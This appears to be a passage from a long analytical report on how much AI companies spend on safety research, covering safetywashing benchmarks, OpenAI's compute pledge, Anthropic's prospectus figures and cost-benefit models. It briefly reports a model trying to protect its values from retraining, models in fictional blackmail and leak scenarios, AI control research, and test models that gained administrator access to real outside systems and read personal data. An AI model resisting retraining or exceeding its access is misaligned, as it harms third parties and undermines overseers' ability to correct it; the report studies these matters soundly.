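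This result is about companies that build products on a language model. It doesn't cover competition between frontier developers, because the main economic model has only one provider. According to an appendix, rival providers would lower the fees without changing safety investment. But nobody in the economic model gains by releasing first, so it can't be used to rebut the argument that a race makes developers careless.

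### Audits, fines and subsidies

A regulator could require the finished chatbots to reach a minimum level of safety. Agencies whose chatbots fell short would have to train them more, and the provider would do at least as much safety work as before. A very strict minimum could make the language model so expensive that the agencies stopped using it.

Auditing the provider has a weaker effect. If an audit makes the provider collect more examples, the agencies collect fewer, so the total stays at 2,000 until the provider's training alone is equivalent to more than 2,000 examples. A strict audit could also drive the provider out of the market.

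Fines raise *b*, and subsidies lower the cost of training. In the example, a fine that doubled the cost of accidents would raise the total from 2,000 to about 2,800 training examples, and so would a subsidy that halved the price of each one. The fine reduces profits and might slow the adoption of AI, while the subsidy needs public money. If the aim is safer chatbots, the subsidy should go to the agencies while they are adding their own training, because a subsidy to the provider would only move work from the agencies to the provider.

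If existing liability shifts from the agencies to the provider, only the fee changes, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability could raise or lower investment. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages training, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest in it.

Tsoy lists several limits. The firms are alike, regulators enforce their rules perfectly, the results depend on particular equations, and the language model doesn't let one firm drive the others out. The model also covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training, not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful. This is hard to reconcile with Shah's account of building Gemini, Google's main AI model. He told Wiblin that Gemini has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as speed and fluency in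 many languages, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make it worse at meeting others.

### Where people outside the market come in

Tsoy's model has no separate term for people who neither buy nor sell anything. An appendix adds harm to consumers that fines don't cover, but only to the measure of welfare, so it changes which level of safety would be best without changing what any company does. Counting this harm can lower the best level, because safer chatbots reduce costs, firms then sell more, and some accidents happen however good the training is.

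An injury to a stranger affects a company's decision only if it counts toward *b*, through a court, a regulator or a scandal. If accidents cost the company nothing, *b* is zero and the formula gives no additional safety training. The model therefore supports the optimistic view for faults that customers notice, but it doesn't weaken the argument about third-party harm.

### Safety research that became a product

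Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example of safety research that companies can sell. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the first model to give answers the second rates highly. According to Delaney and colleagues, researchers developed the method for safety, but it also made models more helpful to users. It makes chatbots less offensive too, which protects a company's reputation.

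A company has two reasons to pay for such research, and it would keep paying even if it cared only about sales. We should count this spending if we want to know how safe today's products are, but leave most of it out if we want to know how much a company spends on safety beyond what its customers reward.

RLHF may also stop working for the systems that worry safety researchers most. It relies on people recognising a good answer, which gets harder as models take on work that few people understand. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues thought debate was too undeveloped in 2024 to help the products then on sale, so it did less for a company's reputation than RLHF. Companies can therefore have much less commercial reason to fund the next stage of the same research.

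Shah thinks that much alignment research resembles capability research, in that researchers find something that goes wrong, or soon will, and fix it with ordinary machine-learning methods. He infers that AI systems able to speed up capability research should eventually speed up alignment research almost as well, provided the company is willing to use compute for it. But a company might prefer to use that compute on something it can sell.

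### The safetywashing study

If some safety properties improve whenever models become more capable, companies will supply them without a separate safety budget. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested which safety properties improve with capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the single combination of test results that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for 71% of the variation.

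The researchers then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means the most capable model is the least safe. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
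|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a larger model, which it wanted to do anyway, and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They criticised Google DeepMind for using one version of a bias test as a safety measure even though its correlation with capability was 0.77.

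The paper gives reasons besides public relations for why capability work is presented as safety work. Researchers may describe it that way to win grants, and people often assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. The paper recommends directing safety research at problems that larger models don't solve.

A high correlation doesn't prove that greater capability makes models safer by itself. The companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety training, in which case part of the improvement comes from deliberate work. The weapons result has the opposite problem, because a model that knows no biology gets an excellent score only by being useless. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that GPT-5 might reasonably rank below the much weaker GPT-2 on safety, because GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon.

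A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary, objected to their use of both correlation and "slope", which is how much a safety score rises with capability. The reader thought slope alone might be enough to identify safetywashing. If the best model scores 71% and the worst 70%, no company will advertise the difference, however closely the scores follow capability.

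### Later tests of the link with capability

The researchers also warned that the correlations could change. TruthfulQA had followed capability less closely among weaker models, and they predicted a similar change for sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini models, partly fits that prediction. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash (1.94 against 1.71). In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic (1.46 against 1.53). One company's models can't establish a general trend, and a change in training could explain the improvement just as well as size.

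*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the wider idea on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with two exams. Models with better exam results did better on customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44) and hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When newer models were added, bringing the total to about 40, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks.

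With so few models, none of these numbers is precise, and Wang and colleagues call the work exploratory. They also found that models from different developers could differ a lot in safety even when their exam results were similar. Developers' choices therefore seem to affect safety, although the study can't show which ones do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only 0.10 between safety and general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was capable and much safer.

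An AI model's better performance can be mistaken for greater caution. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models that write plans for robots. Larger models produced more safe plans, but mainly because more of their plans could be carried out. Across 18 open models, awareness of danger improved only about a sixth as fast as the ability to plan.

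Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely, although it left out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and cites several in which more capable models were easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, the most capable of 15 models was barely better at avoiding harm than a much less capable one. Companies can't count on general progress in capability to solve these problems, so someone has to pay for work aimed at them.

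### What companies leave to others

The published research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI gives an idea of what companies choose to fund. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development from the three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback, which includes RLHF, accounted for 39% of them. Another 24% were on interpretability, 13% on robustness and 11% on testing models for dangerous abilities.

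Companies fund some safety research that they can't readily sell today. Few customers pay for a diagram of a model's inner workings, yet interpretability was the second-largest area in the count of published research. Companies may fund it out of curiosity, conviction or an expectation of future regulation. It may also rank high partly because companies can publish it without telling attackers how to defeat their safeguards. The count excludes unpublished research, so it may understate areas where secrecy matters more.

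Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three areas. They found two papers on safety by design, which aims to build systems with mathematical proof that they will behave in certain ways. They found one on building models that deceive people on purpose, to test whether safety methods catch them, and none on the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Anthropic has since shown a model trying to protect its values from retraining. That work is close to the research on deceptive models, so the forecast for that area may have been too pessimistic.

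The review also found no company papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely when it might be working against its developers. Redwood Research, a non-profit, published influential early work on it. Shah told Wiblin that this had probably been the most useful outside research for Google DeepMind, which had always planned to monitor its models but lacked a good way to evaluate the monitoring. He expects the company to rely on control methods when it argues that Gemini is safe to use internally. An outside organisation paid for the uncertain early research, and a company adopted the results once they were useful.

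Outsiders can't fill every gap this way. Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and that too little of it covered what happens after release in areas such as healthcare, finance, misinformation and addictive features. A company that profits from the time people spend with its chatbot has little reason to find out whether they are addicted. University researchers have a reason to study this but often lack the data, so Strauss and colleagues want companies to give them access.

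Companies can also be slow to use research that already exists. Shah says his team has plenty of ideas but needs people who can build them into Gemini without breaking something else. DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time, so hiring another engineer may improve safety more than publishing another paper.

Companies are therefore likely to fund research on faults that paying customers notice, and to adopt other methods once someone has shown that they work. They are least likely to pay for early research that any rival could use, or for studies of harm to third parties or harm they would rather not find. They fund much of the research between these extremes, including interpretability, because they care about their reputation and a few executives believe in the work, so funding could shrink if either changed.

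## What AI companies have promised and disclosed

No frontier developer seems to publish what it spends on safety research, so outsiders have to rely on company accounts, company statements, press reports based on insiders, and counts made from public data. Accounts are the most reliable because auditors check them, but they don't separate safety from other spending. The figures on safety are less certain, and the best known comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

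### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to speed up the work. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) therefore promised staff and "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

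OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to alignment. For every $1 billion of that compute, the pledge was worth $200 million, more than the $180 million that 300 company safety researchers might have cost in 2022. The pledge did not cover compute bought later, so it was less than the 20% of all OpenAI's compute that press reports often described. It was also not reserved for the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the team its chief bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so the compute they used could count too. Safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT was separate.

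The wording also didn't specify a schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a *Fortune* investigation, quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The table compares these readings using invented numbers, which assume that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and had a million by the fourth year.

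| Reading of the pledge | Chips for alignment in each of the first three years | Chips for alignment in the fourth year | Share of all chips in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 17,000 | 1.7% |

Under the first reading, alignment would get four times as much compute over the four years as under either of the others. Under all three, it would end up with a small share of OpenAI's compute if the company grew this fast.

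### What the Superalignment team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between budgets. The team still published some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

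Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike supported their account under his own name, writing after he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

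Tech Brew, summarising a later article in *The New Yorker*, puts the team's share of compute at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The slowest schedule would have given the team about that much in its first years, so the low share doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The four years run until July 2027, but OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after ten months and moved those who remained to other jobs in the company. It could still meet the pledge through other teams, though it doesn't seem to have published anything that would let outsiders check. Kahn's report is therefore strong evidence that the team went short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge. To make the pledge easy to check, OpenAI would have had to specify the number of chips, the dates, and the teams whose work counted.

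OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike's criticism. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. Testing a model before release also protects its sales, so they were moving towards the kind of safety work that a company has the most commercial reason to fund.

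### Departures from OpenAI's safety staff

Kahn counted at least six safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike, from different teams, who had left OpenAI in the months before May 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a larger loss that August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence were left. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, had also left. Kokotajlo thought the researchers had given up one by one as the company concentrated on products.

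His estimate tracks only one group of people, so it leaves out anyone OpenAI hired to replace them. It also excludes staff who worked on the safety of current models. Some former Superalignment members were doing similar work on other teams. McAleese's rough guess of 15 full-time equivalents at OpenAI in 2025 suggests the company had not rebuilt the group.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, think that people in AI safety exaggerate the danger AI poses to humanity. If they are right, OpenAI may have lost little of value when these staff left.

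Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, a count of OpenAI's papers understates how much safety research its staff did, and rivals and universities benefited less from that research because they couldn't read the unpublished work.

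### An outside count of safety staff

The companies don't publish the number of people who work on safety either. Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, asked several of them for it, and they declined. For her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, she had Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* That was about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

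Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, counting people who keep AI systems secure or stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and participants in schemes that pay people for reporting faults. Many of these people probably do no research, and some may not be employees. Glass.ai also counted some people with vague job titles such as "member of technical staff", but it probably missed others who don't mention safety in their profiles.

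OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none gave a better figure. Anthropic said that all its key teams worked on safety, so the estimate of 119 safety staff left out many people whose job was to reduce risks from advanced AI. The objection is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had said how many people the estimate missed. If Glass.ai found only half the safety staff at the four companies, the true number would be 746, or less than 7% of employees.

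The 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March 2026 were probably between 2% and 6% of its workforce. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170% more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That implies just under 2,000 in September 2025, and the number in March 2026 was probably somewhere in between. In 2021 Hogarth and Benaich had put the share working on alignment at 42%. Even if Anthropic had three times as many safety staff as Glass.ai found, their share had fallen a long way. The number of safety researchers could still have risen, because the company grew so much.

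Olson sees another sign of thin investment in Anthropic's "constitution", an 84-page set of moral guidelines for its AI model Claude, because one person was its main author. She also cites DeepMind's research on protein folding as a small project that attracted a lot of publicity. It won DeepMind's chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize, although only about a dozen of some 4,000 employees did most of the work. But this also shows that a dozen people can produce very important research, so a small safety team may still achieve a lot.

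### What Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI disclose

Google DeepMind told Olson that an "extensive team" across the company contributed to safety, and xAI didn't reply. She did not include Meta in her count. There seems to be no published figure for safety spending at any of the three. Google and Meta include AI in the accounts of much larger businesses, and xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, so even exact figures for each group's total research costs would reveal little about its safety spending.

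The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Glass.ai's count leaves 254 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. Even if all 254 had worked for OpenAI at $600,000 each, they would have cost $152 million, or 0.4% of its spending. That estimate excludes their compute, which may cost more than the staff do.

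### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic has disclosed much more. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company gives American regulators before it sells shares to the public. It filed an amended version on 2 November. Auditors check the annual accounts in such a document, but usually not the latest quarterly results.

The table's figures for 2025 come from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), which describes a draft of the filing that reporters read in September. Figures for the first half of 2026 come from The Indian Express, and those for the third quarter come from Financial Express and the research firm Sacra. Operating costs for 2026 are revenue plus the operating loss.

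| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.65 billion | $7.33 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $8.95 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $9.86 billion |

Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's costs in each period, but this item combines the compute used to train models with the compute used to run them for customers. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. The same chip could therefore be used for customers at one time and for a safety experiment at another.

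The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* noted that the September draft contained no figure for safety research, and press accounts of the public version and the amendment report none either. Investors complained about other gaps. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* lists third-quarter revenue and a table of contracts among the items Anthropic left blank in October and supplied in November. There was no blank for safety research because companies don't have to report it separately.

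Without a figure for safety spending, the accounts don't show whether it is rising or falling. Anthropic's total costs rose from $12.65 billion in 2025 to about $46 billion in 2026, at the annual rate for the first nine months. If its safety spending had doubled from $200 million to $400 million over the same period, the share of costs going to safety would have fallen from 1.6% to 0.9%. The published totals would be the same if Anthropic had instead cut safety spending to nothing and spent the money on new products. Nobody can use these totals to check a promise like OpenAI's, either. Judging whether Anthropic underinvests requires knowing roughly how much it already spends on safety, and then asking what another dollar would achieve.

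### Safety's share of Anthropic's compute

According to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic said in a September blog post that safety received 6% of its compute for AI research and development during a sample week in July. Safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research, in which AI systems do much of the work, was 12%. These figures are not in the company's accounts.

These percentages come from the company and cover one week, but together with the accounts they allow a rough estimate in dollars. The week fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure. If a fraction *r* of this paid for research and development, the compute used for safety cost

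0.06 × *r* × $9.86 billion.

Anthropic hasn't said what *r* is, so the table gives three possible values.

| Share of compute used for research and development | Safety compute in the quarter | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $148 million | $0.6 billion |
| 50% | $296 million | $1.2 billion |
| 75% | $444 million | $1.8 billion |

Even the lowest estimate of Anthropic's safety spending is about $600 million a year, the top of ChinaTalk's range for all Western safety philanthropy. It is also about eight times the $71 million that Anthropic's 119 safety staff would cost at $600,000 each. If these estimates are even roughly right, most of Anthropic's safety spending goes on compute rather than staff.

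The estimates could easily be too high. A week in which Anthropic tested a new model might include much more safety work than an ordinary week, and the company may count tests that it would have run anyway to protect its sales. The infrastructure total may also include things other than research and customer use. Anthropic also rented $5 billion of compute on short contracts that quarter, at much higher prices than under its long-term agreements, which raises the cost of each experiment without adding any research.

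Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, while OpenAI's 20% pledge also covered compute for customers, so the two can't be compared directly. If Anthropic uses half its compute for research, 3% of its total compute goes to safety. That is more than the 1% to 2% reported for the Superalignment team, though that team was only one part of OpenAI's safety work. The shares in Gan's scenario imply that 9% of research compute would go to safety, more than Anthropic's 6%.

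Safety's higher share of the compute for AI-driven research suggests that safety researchers rely more on AI than their colleagues do. If AI-driven work takes a quarter of all research compute, safety's 12% of that quarter is 3% of the total. The other half of safety's 6% overall share comes from the remaining three quarters, where safety gets only 4%. If AI systems do more of the research in future, a company that keeps these proportions will devote a growing share of its compute to safety. But one week's figures can't show whether Anthropic will keep them.

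### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic presents its mission as a reason to trust it. Its 318-page prospectus uses "Company Purpose", its phrase for the mission, 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives its directors more freedom to spend money on preventing harm to outsiders, but the law doesn't specify how much they must spend.

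Outside shareholders will have little say in how much Anthropic spends on safety, whether they want it to spend more or less. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board.

Anthropic also argues in the prospectus that it has to build more powerful AI to make AI safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* This may be partly true, since researchers can't study the faults of a model that doesn't exist. But if the company accepted the argument without limits, it could describe almost all its capability research as safety spending.

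In its draft prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on it are unclear. It said it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Companies rarely describe so plainly the conflict between safety and competition that the race models predict. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, Anthropic also warned that AI-assisted research could make its models' abilities grow faster than its safety measures.

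The Indian Express reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion, so those customers paid it $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement would reduce its income. Some of them may have broken only commercial terms and endangered nobody. But even if only a tenth of the money came from dangerous uses, catching them all immediately would have cost Anthropic about $200 million in sales.

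In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as Anthropic's attempt to sound like a normal company. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

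A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company will spend, though. Lawyers list every conceivable risk in it so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, and a company selling shares has little reason to advertise that it would give up profits. Anthropic's actions after its models caused trouble that summer are better evidence.

### Delays and staff moves after the incidents of 2026

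During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, four of Anthropic's models got into the systems of outside organisations. The Indian Express reports that an outside firm's test environment was supposed to be closed but was mistakenly connected to the internet. In one case, an early model gained administrator access to a real system, collected login details and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blamed the faulty setup and found no evidence that its models had deliberately evaded oversight.

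It then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises. Separately, it delayed the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft. Anthropic says it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

Most of these engineers' work is probably not safety research. Closing an accidental internet connection prevents harm, but with methods that every security engineer knows. Keeping Claude running during busy hours mainly helps paying customers. But an engineer who finds a new way to stop an AI system from leaving its test environment is doing research that other companies could use. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 150 do each kind of work.

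Adding all 150 to Glass.ai's count of its safety staff would more than double it, from 119 to 269, even if none of them did any research. At $600,000 each, they would also add $90 million a year to an estimate of safety spending. It is reasonable to count this money as a cost of making AI safe, since the engineers would otherwise be building products. But it should be kept separate from research spending when testing the claim about 100 researchers, who were working on problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

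Delays also cost money, but they don't appear in a safety budget. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $5.7 billion a month. If launching a new model a month late eventually loses the company 5% of one month's revenue, the delay costs about $280 million, three times the annual cost of the 150 engineers. OpenAI accepted a similar cost in September, when it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations.

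So companies do give up revenue for safety, at least after something has gone wrong. Self-interest may explain much of this, since a stolen model could help a rival and businesses are unlikely to buy an AI agent that might break into other people's computers. Anthropic can move the engineers back to product work once the immediate problems are solved, so a headcount a year later might not include them.

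## How much safety research would be enough

Society has enough safety research when the next dollar spent on it would remove less than a dollar's worth of risk. Economists have a standard way to value the risk, but nobody has measured how much of it a dollar of research removes, so published estimates of the right amount to spend range from nothing to more than a quarter of national income.

### What it is worth to remove a risk

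Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use roughly this figure to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The newsletter Platypus Economics applies it to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life saved, far less than $10 million, so airbags are well worth their cost.

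By the same reasoning, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist known for his work on economic growth, spreads the payment over the 10 to 20 years before the danger might arrive, or 5% to 10% of income each year.

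The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no amount of research can guarantee. A smaller example is more useful for judging the next grant. Spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it saves 100 lives on average. For a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans, the spending would have to cut the probability by about 1 in 3.4 million. That seems a small reduction, and counting people in other countries would make it smaller still. But nobody can show that another billion dollars of safety research would achieve it.

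None of this depends on how much we value people who aren't yet born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument doesn't extend to companies, because they receive only a small part of the benefit.

### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Let *y* be the person's income, *x* the amount spent on safety, *δ*(*x*) the chance of extinction, and *V* the value of the life that follows if people survive. The person chooses *x* to maximise

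*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*,

where *u* is the satisfaction that consumption brings and *β* discounts the future. At the best level of spending,

*u*′(*y* − *x*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*.

The left side is what the person loses by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is the value of the risk reduction that the dollar buys.

Jones then rewrites the condition in terms of *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

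*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. This ratio is about 180 for an average American. The risk *δ* might be 1%, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls if everyone spends 1% more on safety. Jones finds it plausible that *η* is at least 0.01, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of income. He bases the risk on survey data and the value of life on decades of government practice, but his figure for *η* is only a guess.

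His main calculation replaces *η* with the assumption that half of the 1% risk can never be removed and that each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves what is left of the other half. The best choice in the model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The spending can go to anything that reduces the risk, so research would be only part of it.

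| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
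| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share of GDP to spend would fall from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money would remove most of that risk. If it removed only 20%, the best share would fall to 7.2%, because much of the money would achieve too little.

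Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable. The initial risk was between 0% and 2%, and spending a year's GDP removed between 0% and 99% of the removable part. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. But these percentages depend on the ranges, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that society should spend at least 1% of GDP.

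In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline, by Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about $3 worth. It would buy 60 cents' worth if spending were only a fifth as effective, or 30 cents' worth if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

### A problem with the ten-year cost

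The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the simple calculation. Removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and removes a third of the risk, a benefit worth about $33,000. Jones's March 2025 draft seems to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. If we count the cost of all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is nothing. The simulated shares come from the same equation, so they are probably too high as well.

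Large spending could still be justified, because many AI researchers think the risk is well above 1%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them, in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With the cost counted in full and his other assumptions unchanged, a 5% risk would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk about 16%. The case for large spending therefore depends on either a higher risk than Jones's baseline or more effective spending.

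The effectiveness of the spending is the harder of these to judge. In Jones's baseline, spending the first 1% of US GDP, about $290 billion, removes 0.7% of the removable risk. That sum is nearly 500 times the top estimate of yearly Western philanthropy for AI safety. The first few billion dollars might do far more good per dollar, since a small field probably still has cheap and valuable work to do. They might also do nothing, if the central problems are too hard or the researchers are working on the wrong ones. Jones told Stanford's business school that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was (Gilson 2026).

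The pandemic comparison that opens Jones's paper doesn't fill this gap. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. That is some evidence of what people will sacrifice to avoid death, although Jones notes that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. But people knew that staying at home reduced infections, and they have no comparable knowledge about AI.

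Since writing the paper, Jones has taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics. He ended the paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research.

### Dividing a company's compute

In a November 2026 working paper, the economist Li Gan considers the narrower question of how a developer should divide its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers during an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. In the paper, a regulator tries to minimize the chance of a permanent loss of human control over AI while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any advance in capability is delayed.

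The starting scenario combines Gan's 50/5/45 split of compute among those three uses with a 75% probability of catastrophe, neither of which was measured. The 75% comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the forecasting group published in August 2026.

Gan assumes that half of the usual progress in safety happens without dedicated compute, for example because a company learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute that safety research gets. If *s* is safety's share, the speed of learning relative to the starting scenario is

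0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 5%).

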